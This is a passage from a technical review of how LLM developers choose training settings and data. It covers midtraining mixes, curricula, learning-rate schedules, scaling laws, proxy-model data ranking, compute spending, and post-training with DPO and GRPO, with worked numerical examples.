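The midtraining mix was about 27% web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions and answers, 8% worked reasoning, 6% instructions and 5% PDFs. The team classed more than half of it as synthetic. They chose the mix from the results of many trials, without a fitted function. Team members proposed datasets and tested each in a short run called a microanneal, typically on 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of web text. They compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they considered 25 sources in 80 microanneals and kept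 five.

The team then tested promising datasets together in full trials of 100 billion tokens, because datasets that help separately may not work well together. The average score rose from 49.7 in the first of five rounds to 53.1 in the last. The team also briefly trained the resulting models to follow instructions, to check whether the gains would survive post-training.

Two deliberately lopsided mixes show what the team had to weigh up.

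| Midtraining mix | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice, non-science | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mathematics, code and reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Without questions and instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

The team considered the final mix a good balance for a general model. A laboratory that mainly wanted a coding assistant could reasonably prefer the mix in the second row. The team also tried using the web-topic proportions from the pretraining search in midtraining, but dropped them because they did no better than the natural proportions.

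Developers often choose data mixtures by trial and judgement. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* reports that allocations based on experience remain common. To assess new datasets for Llama 3, Meta gave them 30% of the mix and its standard data the other 70%. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a small European model whose developers tried a few mixtures for the last tenth of pretraining and settled on 30% high-quality data.

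For long-context training, the Olmo 3 team mixed 34% long documents with 66% midtraining data. In an early trial, this mix lowered scores on ordinary tasks by 0.8 points, while a mix with 66% long documents lowered them by 2.5 points. Some developers use fewer than 20 billion tokens for this stage and others more than 800 billion, and they place it before midtraining, after it, or even after the model has learned to follow instructions.

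The team tested the models after each stage.

| After | 7B, mathematics | 7B, code | 32B, mathematics | 32B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 48.4 | 29.8 |
| Midtraining | 59.8 | 31.9 | 69.7 | 39.7 |
| Long-context training | 54.4 | 30.6 | 61.4 | 39.7 |

Midtraining accounts for less than 2% of the tokens, yet it more than doubled the smaller model's score in mathematics. Long-context training then lowered both models' scores by several points. Part of the midtraining gain probably comes from practice for the tests, since one dataset contains 100 variations on each of the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a benchmark that counts towards the mathematics score. The table also can't show whether putting these data last helped, because the model had not trained on most of them before. To measure the effect of order, an experiment has to keep the data the same and change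 only when the model trains on them.

### From easy to hard

In 2009, Bengio and three colleagues introduced curriculum learning, which presents training examples in a meaningful order, usually from easy to hard, as a school does. They hoped that a model trained this way would learn faster and perform better by the end of training. Engineers normally shuffle a language model's pretraining data within each stage.

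*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) trained over 200 models to compare ways of ordering training data, most with half a billion weights and 10 billion tokens. It measured the difficulty of a text in six ways, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary and how far a program could compress it. When the data was strictly sorted by difficulty, most measures gave better results than random order for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, after which the lead shrank. Depending on the measure and schedule, the sorted models needed 18% to 45% fewer steps to match the random baseline. The most lasting benefit came from training on sorted data first and then switching to random order, which raised the average score by up to 3.5%.

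A model trained on sorted data may do well early on only because it saw better text first. To separate the effect of order from that of selection, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the data that some of their models trained on sorted data had seen before reaching their best score, and trained new models on it. The new models did better than the random baseline but worse than the models trained on sorted data. So selection explains part of the gain, and order seems to explain the rest. However, all these runs used a constant learning rate, whereas large models are normally trained with one that decreases.

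In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested whether such effects last. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, thirty times as many as in most of the earlier runs. They compared random order with three curricula that sorted text by the age at which people learn its words, by word frequency and by the variety of its verbs. At 1 billion weights, they had the resources to test only random order and the verb curriculum.

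At 10 to 60 billion tokens, the training orders looked similar. Later in training, the smallest models got worse under random order, and their output layers showed signs of reaching their capacity limit. The curricula reduced this problem in models of up to 160 million weights. The differences were smaller at 410 million weights, and the runs at 1 billion fit the same trend. The curricula did not raise accuracy on every construction. The verb curriculum raised it by about 9 points on average for one kind of question construction, but not at 410 million weights, and the frequency curriculum lowered it by about 14 points for phrases with superlative quantifiers.

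Even these effects may not come from difficulty. Sorting by word frequency moved program code earlier and much of the ordinary web text to the end, so the mix of sources changed along with the difficulty. The extremes of a difficulty scale can also contain junk. Elgaar and Amiri found keyword lists among the texts with the highest scores, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy text explains why sorting by perplexity hurt their models late in training.

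The best order also depends on the task. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, studied this in fine-tuning, using natural measures of difficulty such as the number of blank cells in a Sudoku. Going from easy to hard worked best for Sudoku, with 20.5% correct against 16.4% for random order. Random order worked best for programming, with 60.7% against 58.0%. For arithmetic word problems, a compromise that replaced half the examples at each stage with random ones worked best.

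Their explanation is that training on hard examples sometimes maintains the ability to solve easy ones and sometimes doesn't. They measure this by comparing gradients. If g_i is the gradient for difficulty level i and g_j the gradient for level j, the relative transfer from j to i is

Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i)

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are (2, 0) for easy puzzles and (1, 3) for hard ones. The ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, so a small step on hard puzzles reduces the loss on easy puzzles half as much as a step on easy puzzles would. In the experiments, transfer from hard to easy was strong for Sudoku and much weaker for the other two tasks, where the model needed to keep practising easier examples. A program that used this measure to adjust the proportions beat all the fixed schedules on all three tasks, though only by 1.2 points in programming. Pretraining may plausibly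 work similarly, but this study doesn't test that.

### When the learning rate falls

The learning rate schedule is one reason for the modest results in pretraining, however difficulty is measured. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and so determines how much each document counts. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training because smaller steps reduce the effect of gradient noise. If they also save their best data for the end, those data have the least influence.

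In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, comparing shuffled web pages with pages sorted from the lowest to the highest score on the DataComp-LM quality classifier. The sorted data gave a clearly lower loss when the learning rate was constant, but most of this advantage disappeared with the usual decay, and steeper decay left less of it. Their standard schedule lowered the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.00001, so for the same gradient, a document at the end moved the weights only 1/300 as far as it would have at the peak rate.

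Training on sorted data can work better if the learning rate falls only to about a third of its peak, or if it stays constant and the weights from several late points in training are averaged, which also reduces noise. Combining sorting, moderate decay and averaging raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffled data with standard decay. The gain is modest, but it required no additional data. Earlier studies may therefore have underrated curricula by testing them with learning rates that suited random order.

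The same conflict affects midtraining. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs that kept the amount of computing and the number of midtraining tokens fixed. In the main experiments, models trained on general web text and then received a limited amount of mathematical text, either unmixed at the end or earlier and diluted with web text. The earlier, diluted version gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this period, but saving all the mathematics for the end was better when the learning rate stayed constant.

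Loss on the midtraining data was lowest when the learning rate was still high as the mathematics data was added and was lowered only near the end of training. In all 19 comparisons, the best decay lasted for between 10% and 40% of the training that remained after the new data was added. The largest model had 3 billion weights, and the comparisons did not test ability on a range of tasks.

Timing also mattered in the experiments in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which increased the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This helped when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling along a cosine curve. The report suggests that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new data.

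Even a short run of high-quality data may work best before the very end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to find a better position, which is to run the finished model over its training batches in their original order and see where its loss is lowest. The researchers tested this by inserting the same high-quality data into a different tenth of training each time, and the best position was the one where this loss was lowest. When the learning rate drops in steps, that position can be well before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) likewise reports that models whose learning rate falls to zero have the lowest loss on batches from slightly before the final phase.

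### Why developers use a few large stages

Many recent models, including Phi-4, LongCat-Flash and Olmo 3, train first on broad web data and later on a selected mix. Fine-grained sorting of texts by difficulty is less widely used. It requires a score that ranks billions of texts in a useful order, whereas training in a few large stages only requires developers to recognise that, say, worked mathematics is worth more to the model than an average web page.

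Staging also preserves variety. Each stage contains many kinds of text in random order, and later stages usually keep some of the earlier data so that the model does not forget what it learned. In a fully sorted run, whole types of text may appear only once, at a point in training that nobody chose. Developers can also match the learning rate to two or three stages more easily than to data that changes continuously.

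Training in stages also has practical advantages, which may matter just as much. A sorted corpus is hard to extend, because new documents belong at many different points in a sequence that the model has already partly seen. With stages, a team can keep working on its midtraining data while pretraining runs. For the larger Olmo 3 model, midtraining took only a day and a half, including two parallel runs and the evaluations. A team can repeat a stage this short until it is satisfied with the mix.

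## How training settings are chosen through small test runs

Developers can typically train a frontier model only once at full scale, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes. They therefore choose its size, learning rate and batch size beforehand, using results from models small enough to train many times.

### What the settings do

The best learning rate depends on the curvature of the loss. For example, if a model has one weight θ and the loss is 50θ², the gradient is 100θ, and each gradient step with learning rate η turns θ into (1 − 100η)θ. With η = 0.001, θ shrinks by a tenth per step. With η = 0.01, it reaches the minimum in one step. With η = 0.03, it doubles in size and changes sign at every step, so the loss grows without limit. In a model with billions of weights, the curvature is far greater in some directions than in others, and engineers have to find a workable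 rate by trial.

Engineers also choose how the learning rate changes over time. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. For all but the smallest, the team kept the rate constant to the end of pretraining and, instead of lowering it, averaged the last saved copies of the weights. It then lowered the rate to 10% of its peak during midtraining.

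Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical error of the gradient, but the same text yields only a quarter as many steps. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model with a fully published training run, which used 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, an average of about 4.9 million tokens per step. Batches were smaller at first and grew early in the run.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which keeps the weights from growing too large. It interacts with the learning rate, so engineers can't safely tune either alone.

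### Model size against data

Engineers also have to decide whether to spend their computing power on a larger model or on more text. They use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the losses of small models. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The values of E, A, B, α and β come from the small runs.

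Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget determines the product of N and D. The predicted loss is then lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, the reduction in loss from making the model slightly larger equals the increase from training it on less text. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to weights is the same for every budget, so a hundred times the computing power should go towards ten times the weights and ten times the tokens.

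In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put this ratio at about 20 tokens per weight, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that a much larger share of any extra computing power go into making the model bigger. Both groups extrapolated from fitted curves. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) discusses how tricky such fits are in practice.

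The Chinchilla rule assumes a supply of new text. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, study repeated training on a fixed dataset. For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule recommends at most 250 billion weights, while their formula recommends more weights as computing power grows. At 10²⁹ operations, it recommends almost 7,000 times the Chinchilla figure, divided among several models whose predictions are combined. This figure is extrapolated far beyond any existing model, but it shows how much the recommended size depends on whether more text is available.

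In practice, engineers often choose a model's size to suit its intended use. The K2-Horizon team designed its smallest model for phones and two others for consumer computers. The team trained its 7-billion-weight model on 22 trillion tokens, or about 3,200 per weight. Following Chinchilla's rule with the same computing power would have meant training a much larger model on less text, and that model would have been too large for many of those computers.

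Loss is a convenient target for all these calculations. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds later, so scaling laws for pretraining loss cover only part of the training recipe.

### Carrying the learning rate to a larger model

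Hyperparameter transfer means finding the best settings on small models and using a rule to convert them for a large one. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) distinguishes two common approaches for the learning rate.

One way to choose a learning rate for a large model is to fit a power law to the best rates found at several smaller sizes. Suppose the best rate is 0.004 for a model with 100 million weights and 0.002 for one with a billion. A power law through these points halves the rate with every tenfold increase in size, so it predicts 0.001 for 10 billion weights. Later versions also account for the amount of data. The K2-Horizon team set its learning rates with a rule fitted across model sizes. Four of its models, the largest with nearly ten times as many weights as the smallest, followed almost identical loss curves after normalisation, which suggests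 that the rule was consistent across sizes.

The other approach, maximal update parameterisation (µP), changes the model so that the same nominal learning rate suits every width, meaning the number of units in each layer. Each unit adds up weighted inputs from the layer before, so if it has 1,000 inputs of size 1 and every weight moves by 0.001 in the same direction, the sum moves by 1. With 4,000 inputs, the same change to each weight moves the sum by 4, so the learning rate that worked for the narrow model is too high. With the widely used optimiser Adam, µP divides the rate for such a layer by four, which brings the movement back to 1. It also adjusts the random starting weights and the scale of some outputs.

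*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reviews the original experiments, in which researchers tuned the settings on a model with 40 million weights and then used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports a similar test with a newer architecture and optimiser. The test covered eight learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.03 on models of 0.24, 0.7, 2.27 and 8.02 billion weights, and the same rate gave the lowest training loss at every size.

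That test is weaker than it looks because neighbouring rates in the trial differed by a factor of about two or three, so the true optimum could have shifted somewhat without showing up. Each model also trained on only 1.3 billion tokens, about a sixth of a token per weight for the largest. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research suggesting that transfer with µP works mainly early in training, and that engineers have to adjust weight decay to extend it.

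Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that in realistic language-model runs the assumptions behind µP hold only briefly at the start of training, and that weight decay keeps the updates comparable across widths for the rest of the run. They argue that µP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that it can largely be replaced by modifying the warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also reports that µP transfers the learning rate well even though its assumptions fail, and that part of the effect comes from the layer that converts tokens into numbers. If that layer's learning rate is too low, training becomes unstable.

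Engineers can therefore use transfer without an agreed explanation of why it works, but they have to know which changes it doesn't cover. µP does not directly cover a change in the amount of data. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, the best learning rate differed between models trained for 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps, and was lower for longer runs. Batch size isn't guaranteed to transfer either. GPT-3's developers based it on a measurement of gradient noise, which depends on the data.

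### When a run goes wrong

Settings that worked in small tests can still fail weeks into a large run. *OPT* (2022) gives an unusually frank account of one large run, in which Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 processors. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. These restarts involved no new decision about how the model should learn.

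The team also faced divergences, in which the loss rises and training stops making progress. They found they could rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and continuing with a lower learning rate. The published learning-rate curve shows the changes the engineers made in response to events during training, and each change clearly affected the validation perplexity.

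By 2025, programs were doing some of this work. During the training of *K2-V2*, the predecessor of K2-Horizon, the loss jumped around step 464,000. Monitoring software detected the jump immediately, restarted the job and notified the team through Slack. The developers attribute such spikes partly to aggressive learning-rate schedules and partly to the optimiser, whose running averages of past gradients can lag behind a sudden change.

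When engineers restart training from an earlier checkpoint, the model's history branches. The K2-V2 team joined the checkpoints that led to the final model into a "clean" run and analysed the abandoned branches separately. The final weights contain no trace of those branches, but by dropping them the team chose what the model would learn from. A reader who saw only the curve for the clean run would underestimate how much supervision the training had needed.

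Smaller runs need intervention too. The OPEN-1B team finished its run in seven segments because of engineering problems. After each restart, it repeated some steps and checked that their digital fingerprints matched the originals. It also skipped 10 of the 80,957 steps, in two incidents involving particular batches.

*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent outside the model that watches the run and rewrites the optimiser's code as training proceeds.

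### Ranking datasets with proxy models

Engineers also use small runs to choose data, as the FineWeb and Olmo 3 teams did. They usually train every small proxy model with the same settings, but tune the settings for the winning dataset before they train the large model on it.

A proxy can have fewer weights than the large model but train on the full amount of data, or it can be full size but stop training early. Most commonly, developers reduce both the number of weights and the amount of training data.

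Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, identify a mismatch between the small tests and the final run, which different teams often carry out. The dataset that wins under one learning rate may not be the one with the most potential. In their view, the aim should be to

choose the D that minimises [the lowest V(θ(D, s)) over all settings s]

where V is the validation loss, as in the outer loop. In other words, each dataset should compete under the settings that suit it best. The high correlations between small and large models in DataComp-LM do not settle the matter, because that contest held the settings fixed.

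Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 125 million weights separately on the DataComp-LM corpus and on a variant with stricter limits on repeated phrases within a page. They used two similar learning rates, both typical of normal practice. At the lower rate, the original corpus gave a lower validation loss and better scores on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter variant did better on both measures. An engineer who ran only one of these tests would not have seen that the result depended on the learning rate.

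### Why the ranking flips

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by looking at a single gradient step. Let g be the gradient of the training loss on one dataset, and v the gradient of the validation loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, which describes how it curves. The step changes the weights by −ηg, and a Taylor expansion to second order gives the change in validation loss:

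change ≈ −η(v · g) + (η²/2)(gᵀHg) = −ηa + η²c/2

The alignment a = v · g measures how much a small step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation data. The curvature c = gᵀHg measures how sharply the validation loss curves along that step, and when it is high, a large step overshoots. The alignment term grows in proportion to η and the curvature term in proportion to η², so alignment determines the ranking at low learning rates and curvature can reverse it at higher ones.

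Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and c = 40, while B has a = 0.9 and c = 10.

| Learning rate | Change with A | Change with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.00098 | −0.000895 | A |
| 0.0067 | −0.0058 | −0.0058 | Equal |
| 0.01 | −0.0080 | −0.0085 | B |

The curves cross at η = 2(1.0 − 0.9)/(40 − 10) ≈ 0.0067. If the alignments differed by only 0.01, they would cross at 0.00067. So the more similar two datasets are, the lower the learning rate has to be for alignment to determine their order.

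The expansion shows why a ranking can flip but not which ranking is right. A single step lowers the loss most at η = a/c, where the reduction is a²/(2c), or 0.0125 for A and 0.0405 for B. If each were tuned separately, B would win easily in this example, even though A wins at low rates. Wang and colleagues' recommendation to train proxies with a very low learning rate therefore needs other support.

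A theorem and a large experiment support the method. The theorem concerns random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and never changes. If such a network is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide network, which stands in for a large, well-tuned model. Language models train all their layers, so the theorem makes the method plausible for them but doesn't prove that it works.

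### The test with 23 data recipes

The experiment covered 23 data recipes, based on four kinds of decision that data teams commonly make.

| Decision | Recipes | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of sources | 10 | Shares of web text, research papers and forum answers, or one source left out |
| Choice of corpus | 3 | C4, RefinedWeb or the DataComp-LM corpus |
| Quality filter | 6 | Share of higher-scoring text, from 50% to 100% |
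| Repetition filter | 4 | Limits on repeated lines or phrases within a page |

The proxies had 70 million or 125 million weights. The large models, called targets, had 774 million or 1 billion. For each recipe, the researchers tuned the target over all 72 combinations of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight decay values. They trained more than 20,000 models in all.

They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. At the usual learning rates for these proxies, 0.0003 or 0.001, the correlation with the tuned 774-million-weight model stayed below 0.75. For 23 recipes, a correlation of 0.75 means that a recipe's places in the two rankings typically differ by almost five. At rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of proxy.

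The rank correlation between the GPT-2 proxy and the target with 1 billion weights exceeded 0.95, meaning that a dataset's position typically differed by about two places between the two rankings. Wang and colleagues report this figure for a learning rate of 0.00001 (10⁻⁵), though they illustrate the same comparison with rankings at 0.000001 (10⁻⁶). They recommend rates from one to the other, generally 10 to 100 times lower than normal. A proxy trained this way learns too slowly to be a useful model, but it only has to rank the datasets.

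A team that ranked recipes using small models trained at a standard learning rate, and then tried only the top few on large models, could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would have given. When the small models were trained at very low learning rates, the gap was consistently smaller.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights on mixtures of web text that a quality filter had scored higher or lower. At a learning rate of 0.003, a mixture with 70% higher-scoring text looked best, but when they tuned the rate for each mixture, an even split beat it by more than 0.05. A badly chosen learning rate would therefore have made the filter look better than it was. The filter scored text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, which is only a small part of The Pile, the varied collection used for validation.

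Low learning rates also made the rankings less sensitive to chance, and they worked with various batch sizes and weight decay values. In one test, the ranking of the recipes had a correlation above 0.95 with the tuned targets after 3,000 of 11,000 training steps. A data team could plausibly stop such runs early and save most of the compute.

Wang and colleagues also tested their explanation by summing the alignment between training and validation gradients over the first 2,000 steps. Even at high learning rates, this sum correlated at about 0.88 with the final performance of the tuned targets, while the correlation for the proxies' loss fell below 0.4. The proxies evidently still contained information about the quality of the data, but their final loss was a poor measure of it.

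### How far the rankings carry

These results are strong evidence about small models. The largest target had about 14 times as many weights as the smallest proxy, but the Olmo 3 team used 30-million-weight proxies to choose a mixture for models 230 and 1,000 times as large. The experiments also used each text only once and in random order, whereas Olmo 3's training repeated some sources several times. Wang and colleagues leave repetition and curricula to future work.

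At a very low learning rate, a proxy's results mainly reflect how closely the training data resemble the validation data, so the ranking still depends on which validation set the developers choose. The usual methods for fitting a mixture also use the same settings for every proxy, so their recommendations may partly reflect which mixtures suit those settings.

*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that small runs could eliminate bad fine-tuning recipes, but only a larger run could choose reliably among the good ones. The paper retested seven recipes it had ranked with a model of 1.5 billion weights, this time using a model of 7 billion. The top two swapped places, with almost identical scores, and the third fell to fifth. The bottom two also swapped, but stayed at the bottom.

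Some developers instead try to predict how each recipe's scores will change as the model grows. The K2-Horizon team chose its pretraining mix by predicted benchmark scores at full scale, not by scores in small tests, and ended up with a lot of web text. This fits a proof by Gu and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, that the best ratio of factual to web text can change considerably with model size. But Wang and colleagues also cite DataDecide, a large collection of test runs on 25 corpora, in which such extrapolation did not consistently beat simply ranking the corpora at one small size. It's unclear which approach is better for the largest models, since few laboratories could afford to train one on several recipes.

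### What the search costs

Spending on this experimentation is hard to measure because companies rarely say how they use their computing power. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' research and development computing spending went to final runs, the ones that directly produced released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs |
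|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent more than $9 on other research and development for every dollar it spent on final training runs. MiniMax spent about $3.40, and Z.ai about $7.10.

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, come from documents they published before their stock-market listings in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release. They estimated the number of arithmetic operations in each final run and converted it into dollars:

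cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a processor can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $2.2 million on processors with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴, at 25% utilisation and $2 per processor-hour. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3, which puts the cost of the same run between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain values to estimate the overall uncertainty. For reinforcement learning, their article gives utilisation as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, so that part of the estimate is especially uncertain.

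MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them.

The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, the research organisation that also published Denain and Wu's study. The estimate relies on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The $5 billion combines $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research. The reports listed $1 billion for research, as a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years and doubled the amount. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 processors running for 90 to 165 days. Even with the highest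 values and the highest price, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. So final runs probably made up less than half of the spending, even if 9.6% is imprecise.

The shares measure spending. Experiments use processors less efficiently than a final run does, because jobs fail, wait for one another or need debugging. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic operations than of the spending.

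Only part of the rest went to finding a recipe, because the companies also spent it on basic research, synthetic data and models that they never released. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July 2026. Proxy runs, tuning and data comparisons are part of the remainder, but none of these companies has published how large a part. The 7% figure for tuning in the original µP experiments suggests that a search over a few settings can take little compute, so much of the spending may go to less predictable work on data, architectures and new methods.

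Newer figures for the largest developers are less detailed. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, but the breakdown does not separate final training runs from experiments.

If AI companies spend much of their budget finding out what works, a company that learns this from others should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. Denain and Wu consider this explanation for the larger share at MiniMax, which Anthropic says extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude to train on. Z.ai was also behind the leading laboratories, but its share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few, and the margins of error too wide, to tell how much a follower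 saves by copying a recipe.

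## How people set tasks and rewards after pretraining

After pretraining and midtraining, developers put a model through several stages of post-training, in an order they choose. Ettinger and colleagues used three stages for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, they added examples of tool use.

| Stage | Who supplies the tasks | Who writes the answers | What counts as good |
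|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Public collections, some with real users' questions | Other language models | Engineers' filters and automatic checks |
| Preference pairs | Mostly the same collections | A large model and a small one | Engineers assume the large model's answer is better |
| Reinforcement learning | Public collections, partly rewritten by models | Olmo 3 | Programs, or a language model as judge |
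| Tool use | Benchmarks, users and language models | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5 and other models | Engineers' prompts and filters |

### Example answers and preference pairs

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers token by token. The smaller Olmo 3 Think model trained on 2.27 million such examples. Its team discarded answers that broke off, repeated themselves, mentioned other AI developers or failed automatic tests.

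To decide what to include, the team trained one model on 100,000 examples and others on the same examples plus up to 100,000 more from a single category. Adding requests with precise constraints raised the score on an instruction-following test from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Nearly every dataset helped with something, so the final mix contained part of each. The team also ran what it called "vibe tests", asking the candidate models informal questions before choosing one.

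Engineers even have to teach a model its own name. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains. In early runs without examples about its identity, the model consistently described itself as a Google product, although none of its training data came from a Google model. The team added a small set of dialogues that gave the right name and trained the model on each one three times.

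The second stage for Olmo 3 Think was direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example has a chosen and a rejected answer, and training raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one. The 32-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 wrote the chosen answers and the 0.6-billion-weight version wrote the rejected ones, without anyone comparing the answers individually. Imitating the chosen answers alone lowered Olmo's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

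NVIDIA used human preferences more directly to train the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Its developers trained a second model on people's comparisons of answers, along with some synthetic safety data, and used that model's scores as a reward.

Engineers based the order of the stages on trial runs. The smaller Olmo 3 Think model averaged 70.1 on ten benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Adding DPO raised this to 72.7, adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 71.9, and adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. These are single evaluations, so the smaller differences could be noise.

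Other developers use different sequences. JetBrains went straight from examples to reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one reinforcement-learning stage across all of NVIDIA's environments, which were so numerous that each contributed only a few samples to any batch. Engineers then trained more than ten specialist models and used them to teach the main one.

### Learning from a group of attempts

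In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers and a verifier scores them. Olmo 3 Think was trained this way on about 105,000 tasks. One program compared mathematical answers with reference answers, another ran code against tests, and others checked whether a response followed its instructions. For general conversation, a language model scored responses from 0 to 1.

Models also helped make the checkable tasks. For several coding collections, a model rewrote each problem, solved it and wrote tests for it. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and deleted the tests the solution failed. This removes many bad tests, but it could also remove a good test that exposed a mistake in the solution.

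Olmo 3, Mellum 2 and the Nemotron 3 models all use variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a program calculates an advantage for each attempt i:

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

Here r_i is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

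Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task. Two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

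Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a lot of weight. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that the advantage of a correct attempt is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of correct attempts, which gives 2.65 for one success in eight and 3.87 for one in sixteen. The Olmo 3 and Mellum 2 teams therefore left out the division. With Olmo 3's formula, the advantages in the example are +0.75 and −0.25, but the advantages in a group with identical rewards are still zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

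*DRIFT* (2026) analyses how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability of success | Useful groups, 8 attempts | Useful groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 25% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
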